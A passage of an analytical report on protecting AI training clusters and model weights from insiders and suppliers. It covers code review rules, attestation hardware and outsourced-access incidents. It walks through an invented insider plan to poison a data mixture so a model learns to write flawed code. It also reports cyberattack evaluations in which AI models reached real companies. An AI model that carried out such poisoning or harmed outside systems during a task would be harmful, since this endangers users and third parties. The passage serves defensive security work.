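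The highest level of SLSA's Source track requires two-party review. In an April 2025 post, SLSA called the practice controversial within its community, which had delayed adding it because members could not agree on whether to include it.

Source level 4 closes some of the gaps described above. Reviewers must approve the final version, so an author cannot add unreviewed changes after approval. If an administrator switches a rule off, even for an hour, the record of continuous enforcement breaks and must restart from a later version, so anyone who checks can see the lapse.

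Level 4 also applies to code written by AI agents. Both "trusted persons" must be human, and they can be either the author and a reviewer or two reviewers. Code that an agent submits under its own account therefore needs two human reviewers. A company may exempt a "trusted robot", but only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. An agent that takes instructions from one engineer hardly fits that description. If the engineer submits the agent's work under his own name, one other reviewer is enough to satisfy the rule formally, even if the engineer never read the code.

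A program's SLSA level does not depend on the levels of the outside packages it uses, so a program with a high level can include a poisoned package. The SLSA project is drafting a track for outside packages and another for detecting tampering with the machines that run builds.

### NIST's framework

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework is broader and much less specific, describing the results a software producer should achieve but not how to achieve them. The current draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), recommends that companies keep settings stored as code, like source code, in a repository with restricted access. It also suggests separating development, build and test environments and keeping people out of build systems as far as possible.

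In one of the draft's examples of code review, the owner of a piece of code approves all changes that others make to it. Taken literally, this lets owners change their own code without review, so a company can follow the framework and have no two-party control over the people who know the code best. The draft presents its examples as illustrations, so the framework is still worth following, but this gap is a reason to pair it with something like Source level 4.

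NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) extends the framework to AI. According to an unofficial wiki's summary (*NIST SP 800-218A*), the document calls for protecting training data, weights and configuration parameters, as well as code, from unauthorised changes, and adds a practice of confirming that data is intact before use.

### How training differs from building software

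In 2023 Anthropic argued that SLSA and NIST's framework largely apply to AI, because producing and deploying a model is "almost identical to building software and then deploying it". The comparison is fair for deployment, where a company can check that it is serving the model it intended to, but less convincing for training.

One difference is pace. A researcher may run a dozen versions of an experiment in a day and throw most of them away. If a colleague had to review each one first, research could move no faster than the reviewers. Google lists the step-by-step development of machine learning code among the few cases that do not suit human review before launch. It uses "alternative controls" there but does not say what they are, so the best-documented system of verified software has an unexplained exception for the work that matters most to an AI developer.

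Another difference is that much of a model's behaviour comes from files that are not usually considered code. A settings file controls how fast the model learns and when checkpoints are saved. A data mixture lists the sources of training text and the share each contributes. In reinforcement learning, a reward definition determines which answers score highly, and it may be only a paragraph of instructions to a grading model. A saboteur could do as much damage with these files as with the training program. They often escape review, either because they sit on shared storage where researchers can edit them quickly or because the review rules cover only recognised programming languages. The edits to Grok's system prompt at xAI showed that a few sentences of text can greatly change a model's behaviour.

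Checkpoints can also contain code. The malicious checkpoints alleged in the ByteDance case would have been possible with pickle, a Python format that many developers have used. Pickle rebuilds saved objects by following instructions in the file, which can include running a command. Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used training library, refuse most of these instructions by default, and newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and labels. A cluster that accepts only the safer formats removes this risk more reliably than one that scans pickle files for malicious instructions.

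A model-signing tool computes a hash of each file in the finished model, lists the hashes and signs the list. Anyone who later loads the model can recompute the hashes to check whether a file has changed. This would expose an insider who swapped the weights between training and release. It does not verify how the model was trained, so a model trained on sabotaged data still gets a valid signature.

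A company that suspects tampering can rebuild ordinary software from the same source and compare the results, but it can rarely do the same with a large model. A second training run would cost about as much as the first, and differences in the order of calculations across thousands of accelerators can produce slightly different weights even from identical inputs. A record made during training is therefore much harder to replace afterwards than a record of a software build.

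### One line in a data mixture

An invented example shows how these gaps combine. A company is training a model on ten trillion tokens (fragments of words). One line of its mixture file gives an archive of programming forums a share of 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. An insider has planted posts in that archive that teach a model to write code with a particular security flaw. He changes the share to 0.01. The archive now supplies about 100 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, and the model sees his posts about ten times as often.

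The table follows this change when the file is on shared storage and when the company keeps it in the repository under the same rules as code.

| Link | File on shared storage | File under the same rules as code |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | Nobody reviews the change | A second person sees one number change |
| Build and provenance | Correct, because the program has not changed | Correct, and can include the file's hash |
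| Check at launch | Passes, because the file has the same name and location | Blocks the change unless someone approved it |
| Daily check of running jobs | Passes | Passes if someone approved the change |
| Signature on the finished model | Valid | Valid |
| Signed record of data and settings | Shows the new share, if someone compares it with the plan | Also shows who approved it |

On shared storage, the change gets past every link that acts before or during training. A monitor like the K2 Team's, which looks for jumps in the model's prediction error, would probably not detect the change either, because 99 per cent of the data is largely unchanged.

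Moving the file into the repository helps because the insider must then persuade a colleague, but the colleague sees only "0.001" change to "0.01". Researchers often adjust mixtures, and the insider can say that the model needs more practice at programming. SLSA's Source track requires the system to show reviewers clearly what accepting a change would do, and a comparison of two numbers in a mixture file hardly meets that standard. A better tool would show the reviewer that the change adds 90 billion tokens from the archive, along with who added the archive, when it last changed and a random sample of its contents. The sample might still miss a small number of planted posts.

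The insider could also add more posts to the archive without changing the mixture file, and no review of the file would catch this. The company would need to record a hash of the archive when it approved the data, and have the training job reject the archive if its hash has changed.

The screening of outside data that Thiergart and colleagues propose in the SL5 draft might find the planted posts earlier. People would check some or all of what the software flags, and Thiergart and colleagues also warn of inputs designed to deceive AI models that review code. But the screening applies to incoming data, and an insider may be able to add to the archive after it arrives.

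### Zones, promotion and signed records

Developers can respond by dividing the cluster into zones, reviewing work only when it moves between zones, or keeping signed records of everything that goes into a run. Each measure covers a weakness in the others.

The SL5 draft uses zones to separate a strict enclave for the weights from a looser research network. This suits research well because most experiments need neither the most valuable weights nor the whole cluster. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends a milder version that would let only authorised users start or change a training run, though its controls for the design phase do not include a second person's approval.

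The strict zone is not completely safe even if all its code carries a valid signature. Thiergart and colleagues point out that an insider may be able to combine individually authorised operations to send data out. One answer they suggest is to permit only larger, fixed operations verified to be safe both alone and in combination, though this makes the engineering more complicated.

Reviewing changes only when they are promoted to the main training run keeps the workload manageable. If 200 researchers each launch 20 runs a day and a review takes ten minutes, reviewing every run would take about 670 hours a day, the full working time of more than 80 people. If only ten changes a day are promoted, reviewing each for an hour would take little more than one person's time. These figures are invented, but the gap is so wide that the conclusion would hold even if they were far off.

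SLSA's Source track lets a company protect its main branch and leave experimental branches open. An approval given on one branch does not count on another, so even code already reviewed on an experimental branch needs a new review before it enters the main branch.

Promotion tends to bundle weeks of work into one large change, which makes a hostile line easier to hide. Smaller, more frequent promotions would help. Models can cross the boundary too. A company might start its main run from a checkpoint trained in the open zone, use a model from there to write training data, or adopt one as a grader. Reviewing the code that loads such a model doesn't reveal what the model has learned. A saboteur may also have skewed the experimental results behind the decision to use it.

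Signed records help with these cases. Each record would list the hashes of the program, the settings, each data source, the reward definition and the starting checkpoint. The system that launches jobs would sign the record so that the researcher could not edit it. Every restart and every deliberate change would need a new entry. A record made only at the start would have left out much of what happened in training the K2 Team's largest model, which had many rollbacks. With complete records, a company that discovers a poisoned source can find every model that used it, including models trained on an affected model's output.

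A record does not prevent sabotage by itself, and it can accurately describe a sabotaged run. It becomes a preventive control if the job is blocked from starting or resuming when a hash differs from the approved one. For most developers, it probably makes sense to first put mixtures, settings and reward definitions under the same review as code, then enforce their hashes at launch for important runs, and leave early experiments mostly alone.

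### What developers report

The leading developers' public statements cover parts of this chain. Anthropic said in 2023 that it was implementing SLSA and NIST's framework. SLSA version 1.0, released that year, had dropped the requirements for source code, so a developer could meet it without a second reviewer, but Anthropic was separately introducing two-party control. In 2024, OpenAI described multi-party approval for infrastructure code, and in May 2025, Anthropic described signatures and extra reviews for repositories holding weights or security infrastructure.

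In 2026, OpenAI reported stronger isolation for model-written code. Isolation is a sensible response when agents write code faster than people can read it, because it limits what unreviewed code can access.

Lees and Chuvakin's November 2025 account shows that Google still relies on Binary Authorization for its production services. The exception for machine learning code appears in the 2024 description, and Google may have narrowed it since.

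These statements mostly concern infrastructure, security code and finished services. They leave open whether a researcher at any of the three companies could change a data mixture or a reward definition for a major training run without a colleague's approval.

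## Systems in use: in-house hardware and attestation

A cluster that blocks unreviewed programs relies on the operating system on each machine to enforce the block. An insider who alters the code that starts a machine can change the operating system as it loads. The machine may then report that it is running approved software when it is not, and any check that relies on the report will pass. The usual remedy is a small chip or circuit, outside administrators' control, that inspects the machine's first instructions before they run. Google, Amazon and Apple design such hardware and have published enough to show what it protects and whom a developer still has to trust.

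### Below the operating system

Firmware is software that is stored on a component, such as a motherboard or network card, and runs before or beneath the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson rank tampering with it among the most significant threats to AI data centres. Firmware has high privileges and can bypass many ordinary security controls. A malicious version can survive an operating system reinstallation and a disk replacement.

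The baseboard management controller (BMC) is an obvious route of attack. It is on a separate management network and can change boot settings and install firmware updates. If a company removes an administrator's root access to its training machines but leaves him his BMC account so that he can restart crashed machines, he could use the BMC to install altered boot firmware. That firmware would load an altered kernel, which would give him root again. Rented machines carry a similar risk. Guo and Tomlinson note that a customer who rents a whole physical server may have enough access to attack its boot firmware, and the next customer could inherit the compromised firmware.

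### From power-on to the decryption key

Google Cloud has described how its machines obtain the credential that they need to communicate with the rest of the fleet. The same method could protect the key to a model's weights. In the version below, the first three steps follow Google's account and the rest is a typical exchange with a key server:

1. The machine powers on. Its root of trust keeps the main processor from starting while it tests its own memory and verifies its own firmware.
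2. The root of trust reads the boot firmware, checks the signature and records a hash. Only then does it let the processor start.
3. The boot firmware hashes the kernel before running it, and the kernel hashes the training software. Each hash goes to the root of trust.
4. The machine requests the key to the weights. The key server replies with a random number that it has never used before.
5. The root of trust signs a statement containing the random number, the recorded hashes and a new public key. The matching private key never leaves the machine.
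6. The key server checks the signature against a register of genuine chips, checks the random number, and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.
7. If everything matches, the server encrypts the weights' key with the machine's public key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing, and the machine cannot decrypt the checkpoint.

Steps 1 to 3 are a measured boot, and steps 4 to 7 are attestation.

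Measured boot works because each layer's hash is recorded before that layer runs. Altered boot firmware could record a false hash for the kernel, but the root of trust would already have recorded the altered firmware's own hash. To keep later code from erasing that entry, many designs store one running value, *r*, and update it with each new hash *h* by the rule *r*_new = *H*(*r*_old ‖ *h*), where *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. After one wrong entry, an attacker would have to find an input that brings *r* back to the approved value, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with a modern hash function.

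The random number in step 4 stops an insider from recording a clean machine's answer and replaying it from a compromised one. Forwarding the server's request to a clean machine and passing back its answer also fails, because the answer contains the clean machine's public key, so only that machine can decrypt the server's reply.

Old firmware with a known flaw still carries a valid signature, so Google ties keys to version numbers. Firmware version *X* can obtain keys for versions up to *X* but not for later ones. After fixing a flaw, Google issues new credentials tied to the new version, which a chip running the old firmware cannot decrypt.

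Google's own system checks machines without a live exchange. The credential is stored encrypted on the machine's disk, and the root of trust decrypts it only if the measurements match, so a machine that can use its credential must have started correctly. A live exchange seems better for weights because the server can log every release of the key and refuse the next one.

Neither version verifies what happens after the machine starts, when an administrator with root access could still copy the decrypted weights from memory. A key server therefore adds little protection against administrators unless its approved list contains only systems that don't let anyone log in and run arbitrary commands, and unless changing the list requires two people.

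### Titan and Caliptra

Google's root of trust is a chip called Titan, which it first designed in 2014. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, Titan sits between a processor and the memory chip that stores the processor's boot firmware, so it can read every byte before the processor does. The processor may be a server's main processor, a BMC or a machine learning accelerator. Google's *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement* describes the same arrangement for an Intel chipset and a network card, so Google can check components it did not design.

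The reliability of the key server's register of genuine chips depends on the factory that fills it. An outside contractor assembles and tests Titan chips, so Google has tried to avoid relying on the contractor's staff to protect the secret inside each chip. Machines give the chips their identities in a locked, unstaffed room with four cameras. Each chip generates its own secret and burns it permanently into its circuits. A device called a Scribe collects the matching public key and signs it, but never receives the secret. A Scribe loses its signing key if someone unplugs it and carries it off. Registering a new Scribe takes a quorum, a set number of people from a larger group.

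Google similarly keeps the key that signs Titan's firmware in an offline device under quorum control. This applies multi-party authorisation at the lowest layer of the system, where it probably matters most. Anyone who could sign Titan firmware alone might be able to make Titan chips attest to software that Google never approved.

Titan's main physical weakness is that it is a separate chip connected to the processor by wires. Google says its threat model includes someone who taps those wires to obtain the machine's credential. Newer designs reduce the risk by putting the root of trust inside the processor.

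Caliptra is a shared design for doing this, which Microsoft set up in 2022 with AMD, Google and NVIDIA. *Caliptra* (2025), from CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project, describes a block of circuitry that a chipmaker can add to a processor, an accelerator or a storage drive. The group publishes the specification, circuit design and firmware, and anyone may contribute. The four founders settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so if each has one vote, no company can force through a change alone. The project released version 2.1 of the circuit design in October 2025.

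Caliptra's design is published, so outsiders can look for flaws in it. But CHIPS Alliance leaves the physical integration of the block to each chipmaker, which could connect a sound block badly or add a way around it. A buyer also has no easy way to confirm that a finished chip contains the published circuit.

### Amazon's servers without a login

Amazon claims that none of its employees can log in to the servers behind its modern cloud service, whatever their privileges. The servers use the Nitro System, launched in 2017, which moves storage, networking and management from the main board to separate cards that Amazon designs. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes these cards as having a private connection to the server's BMC, if it has one, which should make the BMC harder for an administrator to misuse. A security chip protects the firmware. A small hypervisor, the program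 that divides a server into virtual machines, has no networking software. AWS's *Passive communications design* describes any attempt by the hypervisor to initiate communication with another component as a sign of a flaw or a break-in.

Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that the system has no equivalent of a root user. Maintenance staff can use only a limited set of commands, none of which can read customers' data. According to AWSInsider (2024), Amazon makes the same claim about servers with GPUs and with its own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia.

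Amazon paid the security consultancy NCC Group to review seven of these claims, including that nobody can log in and that servers run only tested and signed software. *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023) concluded that the design fully supported all seven. Redford and Kuan interviewed Amazon's engineers and read documents that Amazon supplied, but they did no hands-on testing, and their remit excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the cards and physical security. The review is therefore decent evidence that Amazon did not design a login into the system, but it does not rule out a programming error in the hypervisor that could expose a customer's memory.

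Amazon has since tried to rule out some of those errors by mathematical proof. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) describes a small part of the hypervisor that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. The proof covers the core operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and assumes that the hardware and compiler work correctly. Amazon launched the component on servers that use Graviton5, its own general-purpose processor, and plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs. According to slides by AWS (2026), Amazon has also written the limits on its operators into its service terms, so customers can rely on a contract as well as a technical claim.

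Nitro's handling of emergencies is perhaps its most useful feature for a training cluster. Google keeps an offline key for the rare case when everyone is locked out. Redford and Kuan found that Nitro's design excludes emergency procedures that bypass its protections. Amazon instead built the service to tolerate small losses of availability, such as a failed server, as training runs already do. This approach works less well for faults in the training code that appear only across thousands of machines, because an engineer then has to examine the run while it is going wrong.

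Redford and Kuan also point out that Amazon's staff have no business reason to see customers' data. An AI developer's researchers do have reasons to work with the weights, so the developer cannot lock everyone out. Renting Nitro servers protects a developer from Amazon's employees, but the developer's own administrators can still have root access inside the rented virtual machines. Amazon also offers isolated environments called enclaves that keep out the customer's own operators, but these have only ordinary processor cores and memory, not the accelerators that large training runs depend on.

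### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the strictest published design for running AI models. It handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or other device to process itself. It only runs finished models, and its main purpose is to protect users' data, but the way it guards against powerful administrators is also relevant to protecting model weights.

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the original servers used Apple's own chips and a cut-down operating system. Apple left out remote command lines and debugging tools, even for staff dealing with an outage. The servers have no general-purpose logging and can send out only the types of record that Apple specified and audited in advance. All code needs Apple's signature, and nobody can add more while the server is running. Each server also changes its storage encryption keys at every restart and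 keeps no copy of the old ones, so any data left from before the restart becomes unreadable.

Before sending a request, the user's device checks the server's attestation against a public log of approved software. It encrypts the request's key only for servers whose software appears in the log. Apple can add entries to the log but cannot remove one without detection. Apple, or an insider there, would therefore have to make a version that copied users' requests public before the servers could use it to handle them. An AI developer could keep a similar internal log, so that an administrator who approved a malicious program for access to the weights would leave a record he could not delete.

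Apple also checks the hardware, taking high-resolution images of the components before it seals each server and switches on a tamper sensor. When the server reaches the data centre, several teams compare records from independent sources while an observer from outside Apple watches. These checks should catch an added or swapped component, but probably not a malicious change inside a chip.

Apple promised to publish the software of every production version, and in October 2024 it released a security guide, some source code and a simulated server for researchers. The software is still difficult for outsiders to examine. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) object in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that the published programs are compiled, which makes them hard to read, and that outsiders cannot rebuild them from source to check that they match. Dittmar and colleagues had to reverse-engineer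 the part that runs on users' devices to study it.

In June 2026 Apple moved some of this work outside its own data centres for the first time. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces that new workloads will run on Google Cloud, in collaboration with Google and NVIDIA. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that the new servers combine NVIDIA's confidential computing on Blackwell accelerators, Intel's equivalent on the main processors, and Google's Titan as the root of trust. Google Cloud (2026) says the platform meets Apple's security goals. Apple now relies on three other companies' hardware, and because each company's part protects a different component, the other two may not cover a failure in one. However, the move suggests that a company can impose strict rules on hardware it did not design, if the hardware can prove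 what it is running.

### Confidential computing in a training run

In a May 2024 post on secure infrastructure, OpenAI called for accelerators that could prove they were genuine. It also wanted model weights to stay encrypted until they reached an accelerator, and to be decryptable only by an authorised party's accelerators. It called the technology "nascent" and its success far from certain.

By 2026 the technology was in commercial use, but it protects weights better in some places than in others.

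| Where the weights are | Typical protection with confidential computing in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Storage | Encryption, with the key held on a key server |
| Main processor's memory | Encryption by the processor |
| Link between processor and accelerator | Encryption |
| Accelerator's cores and memory | No encryption during computation, but the hardware blocks access by outside software |
| Links between accelerators in one machine | Encryption on newer chips, such as NVIDIA's Blackwell |
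| Network between machines | Usually left to the training software or the network cards |

Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection around the accelerator's cores and memory because the data there is unencrypted. They note that Blackwell relies on a protected area in the main processor to isolate its memory and verify its code. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's processor could therefore expose weights on NVIDIA's accelerator. Ascend-CC, a research design, avoids this by letting the accelerator control its own memory, so the main processor doesn't have to be trusted. NVIDIA does not promise protection against physical attacks, and researchers have already broken some protected processors in the laboratory.

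The last row of the table matters most for training. In a layout like the K2 Team's, the machines exchange the weights, and the corrections to them, over the network at every training step. Someone who can read that traffic can collect the model even if every accelerator is perfectly isolated. The traffic can be encrypted with some loss of speed, but the machines then have to agree on keys. A run with 10,000 accelerators, eight to a machine, has 1,250 machines and 780,625 possible pairs. A single shared key would be much simpler to manage, but it would let any compromised machine read all the traffic.

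Separate keys for each pair would not solve the problem either. Any one machine in such a layout can collect the whole model, so the model is exposed if the key server wrongly admits even one of 1,250 machines. The server also has to admit replacements for failed machines at all hours, and engineers will be tempted to loosen its rules whenever it delays a training run.

NVIDIA announced in January 2026 that its next system, Vera Rubin, would extend confidential computing to a full rack of 72 accelerators. That would protect traffic within the rack, but a frontier training run spans many racks. The best-known large deployment is Apple's, which is for finished models, and NVIDIA describes its accelerators' role there as confidential inference. No developer appears to have described a frontier training run that used confidential computing throughout.

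### Whether to build hardware in-house

Designing hardware in-house can reduce the number of companies that a developer has to trust. A server's motherboard, BMC, network card, storage controller and accelerator may each run firmware from a different maker. Each maker typically holds a key that can sign updates its component will accept, so a dishonest employee at any of them is a potential insider in the cluster. Google signs the boot firmware of the processors that its Titan chip guards, and Titan checks that signature at every start and update, so a supplier's signature alone is not enough.

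A company that writes its own firmware can also read all of it and remove what it doesn't need. Amazon could attempt a mathematical proof partly because it had written a small, separate component for the purpose. Apple could leave out remote command lines because it controlled the whole operating system. A customer who buys a standard server can switch off some management functions, but often has to trust the maker's word that they are off.

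Even Google, Amazon and Apple rely on outside foundries, such as TSMC in Taiwan, to make the chips they design. Google's sealed room keeps a contractor's staff away from Titan's secrets, but it does not show whether someone altered the circuit earlier in production.

The company's own chip designers and firmware authors also become insiders. They know where the weaknesses are, and one of them could add a flaw that looks like a mistake. An insider could also steal the in-house design, as in Linwei Ding's case at Google.

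Secrecy about in-house designs makes mistakes harder to find. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, warns that proprietary designs make AI hardware difficult for independent researchers to study. According to the paper, current hardware is probably poorly defended against attacks that infer secrets from power use or electromagnetic signals. This criticism applies to NVIDIA too, but researchers can buy an NVIDIA accelerator and take it apart, while a chip that never leaves its owner's data centres can be examined only by people the owner chooses.

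Most developers cannot afford a full in-house design. But a root of trust is a far smaller project than an accelerator, and much of the security benefit seems to come from controlling the root of trust and the management firmware. A developer could buy accelerators, require them to include an open root of trust such as Caliptra, and run its own key server. The developer would have to start before the chip's architecture is settled, as Thiergart and colleagues advise.

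### Laboratories' own chips

Google is the only leading AI developer with a long record of training its models on its own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). It developed them mainly to limit costs. In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres, and it designed the first TPU to avoid that. Titan is a separate security chip that does not run computing workloads. Google Cloud mentions accelerators among the processors Titan can protect, but does not say which TPUs have it or whether access to Gemini's weights depends on it.

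Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design AI accelerators. Anthropic trains on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's. The Amazon and Google chips are in-house hardware for the companies that design them, but Anthropic uses them as a customer, so it depends on Amazon's and Google's signing keys and staff.

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would design its own accelerators and work with Broadcom, an American chip company, to develop and deploy them. The plan was for 10 gigawatts of capacity, with the first racks due in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029. The announcement emphasised performance and capacity and gave no details of a root of trust or attestation. OpenAI could use the project to build in the features it asked for in 2024, but it does not need to own the chip design to get them, and NVIDIA already offers some.

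The partnership may not reduce the number of outsiders OpenAI has to trust, either. OpenAI plans to keep using NVIDIA's chips alongside its own, so it will still depend on NVIDIA's firmware keys. It will also have a second set of accelerator firmware to protect, which Broadcom's engineers, among others, could alter.

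## Security risks of outsourced parts

A developer that designs its own accelerators, as OpenAI is doing with Broadcom, still depends on other companies for most of a training cluster. These companies own the building, write the firmware, run the cloud platform, maintain the software libraries and hire the people who grade the model's answers. Many of their staff can affect the model or the machines that hold it, but few have an account in the developer's approval system. A rule that a colleague must approve each request for root access therefore does not cover most of them.

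### Who is responsible for each layer

Cloud providers usually promise to secure the platform and leave customers to secure whatever they run on it. The boundary depends on the product. A developer that rents virtual machines patches the operating system inside them, and the provider patches everything underneath. A developer that rents whole physical servers (bare metal) controls nearly all the software, but the provider normally keeps control of the BMC and the management network. In a managed service, the provider also maintains the operating system. When somebody finds a flaw near the boundary, each company may assume the other has fixed it.

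Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared data centres. Users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator has to protect itself from hostile code a customer might run. The table gives a typical division of responsibilities for an AI developer, though contracts vary.

| Part | Whose staff | What they can reach | Do the developer's approval rules bind them? |
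|---|---|---|---|
| Building | The landlord's guards, electricians and cooling technicians | Rooms, cables and, if left alone, the machines | No, only the landlord's rules and the lease |
| Servers and firmware | Engineers and repair staff at the makers | Code beneath the operating system, through signed updates | No, but the developer or its provider can test an update before installing it |
| Cloud or bare-metal operator | Administrators and data centre technicians | The hosts under the developer's virtual machines, or the BMCs of its rented servers | Only for requests that the operator sends to the customer |
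| Open-source libraries | Volunteers and other companies' programmers | Whatever a job that loads the library can reach | Not when they write the code, but the developer can review a version before using it |
| Office software | The vendor's staff | Names, messages, documents and sometimes login credentials | No |
| Data contractors | Workers whom a vendor recruits | Models under test, grading rules and training examples | Only inside tools that the developer runs |
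| Outside evaluators | Researchers at testing firms | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | Partly: the developer controls the model, the evaluator often controls the test environment |

A developer can enforce its rules on outside staff only where their work passes through a system it runs. It can restrict a contractor who logs in to its grading tool much as it restricts an employee. It cannot restrict a firmware engineer at a chipmaker in this way, and can only decide whether to install the engineer's firmware.

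No AI developer appears to have reported an incident involving building staff, so the case for escorting them rests on threat analyses such as the SL5 draft. Incidents involving the other outsourced layers are better documented.

### Firmware and containers

AMI, an American company, writes MegaRAC, the firmware that runs the BMC in servers from many makers. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2024-54085, that let an attacker skip the BMC's login. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10. Eclypsium confirmed it on machines from Asus, ASRock Rack and HPE, including the Cray XD670, an HPE server for AI training with eight NVIDIA accelerators. An attacker could take over the server, change its firmware or damage it permanently. AMI issued a fix the same month, but each server maker then had to adapt it, and each operator had to install it machine by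 machine.

Requiring a second person's approval for BMC accounts would not have helped, since an attacker could exploit the flaw without an account. Putting the BMCs on a separate management network keeps most outsiders away from them, but the provider's technicians work on that network. An attacker could also exploit the flaw from the server's own operating system, so one bare-metal customer could have left altered firmware for the next.

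In June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to have used. It was the first BMC flaw on the list. CISA did not name the attackers or their targets, so it is unclear whether anyone has used the flaw against an AI cluster.

In July 2025, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which lets programs in containers use NVIDIA's accelerators. Many AI clusters depend on the toolkit. In versions up to 1.17.7, a malicious container could break out and gain root on the host machine (CVE-2025-23266). If several customers shared the machine, the attacker could then read or alter the others' data and models. Giving each customer a separate virtual machine would confine the damage to one customer, and Wiz advised against relying on containers as the only barrier.

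The flaw is just as serious inside a single company. A researcher allowed to launch jobs but not to have root access could have given himself root without asking anyone. The approval system would still have been working, but its records would have shown no request.

Wiz estimated that 37 per cent of cloud environments contained the vulnerable software, but this figure doesn't measure break-ins. A vulnerability report shows that certain versions could be exploited until the flaw was fixed, but it usually can't show how often anyone exploited them. The lack of known victims is weak evidence that there were none, because an intruder with root access can edit the logs. Such reports are also an unfair way to rank suppliers, since researchers find more flaws in products they can buy and take apart.

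More flaws of this kind seem likely. Guo and Tomlinson say that intense demand for AI hardware has shortened design cycles and created a concentrated and poorly secured supply chain. They also warn that accelerators may keep one customer's data in memory after a job ends, where the next customer could read it.

### Open-source libraries

A training job loads code from dozens of outside packages. Between 25 and 30 December 2022, people who installed the nightly test version of PyTorch on Linux could receive a malicious package called torchtriton instead of the genuine package of the same name. It collected system details, login keys and files from the user's home folder and sent them to an outside server. Users downloaded it more than 2,000 times. The person behind it claimed to be doing security research. The stable version of PyTorch was not affected.

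On a machine that held model weights, the same package could have read anything the job could read. A developer could have avoided it by accepting only package versions whose hashes a reviewer had approved. Anthropic (2026) still publishes similar plans from October 2024 to scan every incoming package, admit only those it considers secure, and require a record of where each came from.

Such checks assume that the project's own build machines are secure. In January 2024, the security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski described how, in summer 2023, they had gained control of machines that PyTorch used for building and testing. They obtained credentials that would have let them tamper with official releases. They reported this to Meta, which had created PyTorch, and did not publish a harmful version. A tampered release would have come from the official source under the official name.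 A provenance check would have caught it only if the provenance record came from a system that the researchers did not control.

The maintainers of a popular library are insiders of a sort at every company that uses it, and none of those companies vetted them. Reviewing each new version takes time, and delaying updates for review also delays security fixes. A reasonable compromise is to let experiments in the open part of a cluster use new versions freely, but restrict jobs that can read the most valuable weights to a fixed list of versions.

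### Office software and data contractors

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used its API website. In November 2025 an attacker copied a data set from Mixpanel's systems. It contained the names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers of some OpenAI customers, but no conversations, passwords or keys. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers about fraudulent messages. The breach did not come close to exposing model weights. The stolen data would mainly help an attacker write convincing emails to customers whose accounts are worth stealing.

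The breach at Mercor in 2026 came closer to the training process. Mercor recruits specialists who write and grade training material for AI developers. The company said it was one of many affected by a malicious version of LiteLLM, an open-source library for connecting software to AI models. Meta reportedly paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. A compromise of one outside supplier had led to a breach at another, and none of the developers using Mercor could have blocked the package on Mercor's machines. Files at such a company may reveal which skills a developer is training and how it grades answers, the sort of secrets that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want to protect.

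Contractors may also get more dangerous access than the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors vetted them. If one person in 2,000 wanted to misuse a model (an invented rate), that group would include 25 such people. The 133 million exchanges average about 2,660 per person, far too many for people to read, so only an automated check could have covered them all.

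In April 2026 an outside tip also revealed that contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained an access key and used Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. They took no weights. Multi-party authorisation over the weights would not have prevented either episode, because nobody needed the weights to use the model. The useful controls were simpler, such as applying the same filters to contractors as to customers and issuing keys that work from only one tool.

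### Evaluations that reached real companies

Developers hire outside firms to test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks, and often switch off safeguards for the test. In 2026 some of these tests reached real companies. Anthropic blamed another company's misconfigured environment for its three incidents, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration by its partner Irregular, a security firm that builds and runs such tests.

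These explanations may well be accurate, but they don't settle who should have noticed the fault. The evaluator built the environment, and the developer supplied a model that it knew could break into computers. The companies at the other end had no contract with either. A second person at the developer could have approved the test without learning of the fault, because an approver sees a description of the environment, not its actual connections.

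A better arrangement would have a program inside the environment try to contact an outside address just before each run. The test would start only if the attempt failed and a named person at each company had signed off on the result. This two-party control makes collusion less likely because the parties work for different firms, and it leaves a record of who accepted the risk.

Without such a record, outsiders have to ask. In a follow-up to an August 2026 letter, the office of US Rep. Casar lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered. They include whether the three incidents are the only ones, what the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed had covered, and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. The firm that ran the environment may have some of the answers, so holding only the developer to account is awkward.

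### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

The most detailed public argument about outsourced access is Oliver Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published it in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft's data centres would host Claude. The argument concerns machines that run finished models, but those machines hold the same weights that a training cluster produces.

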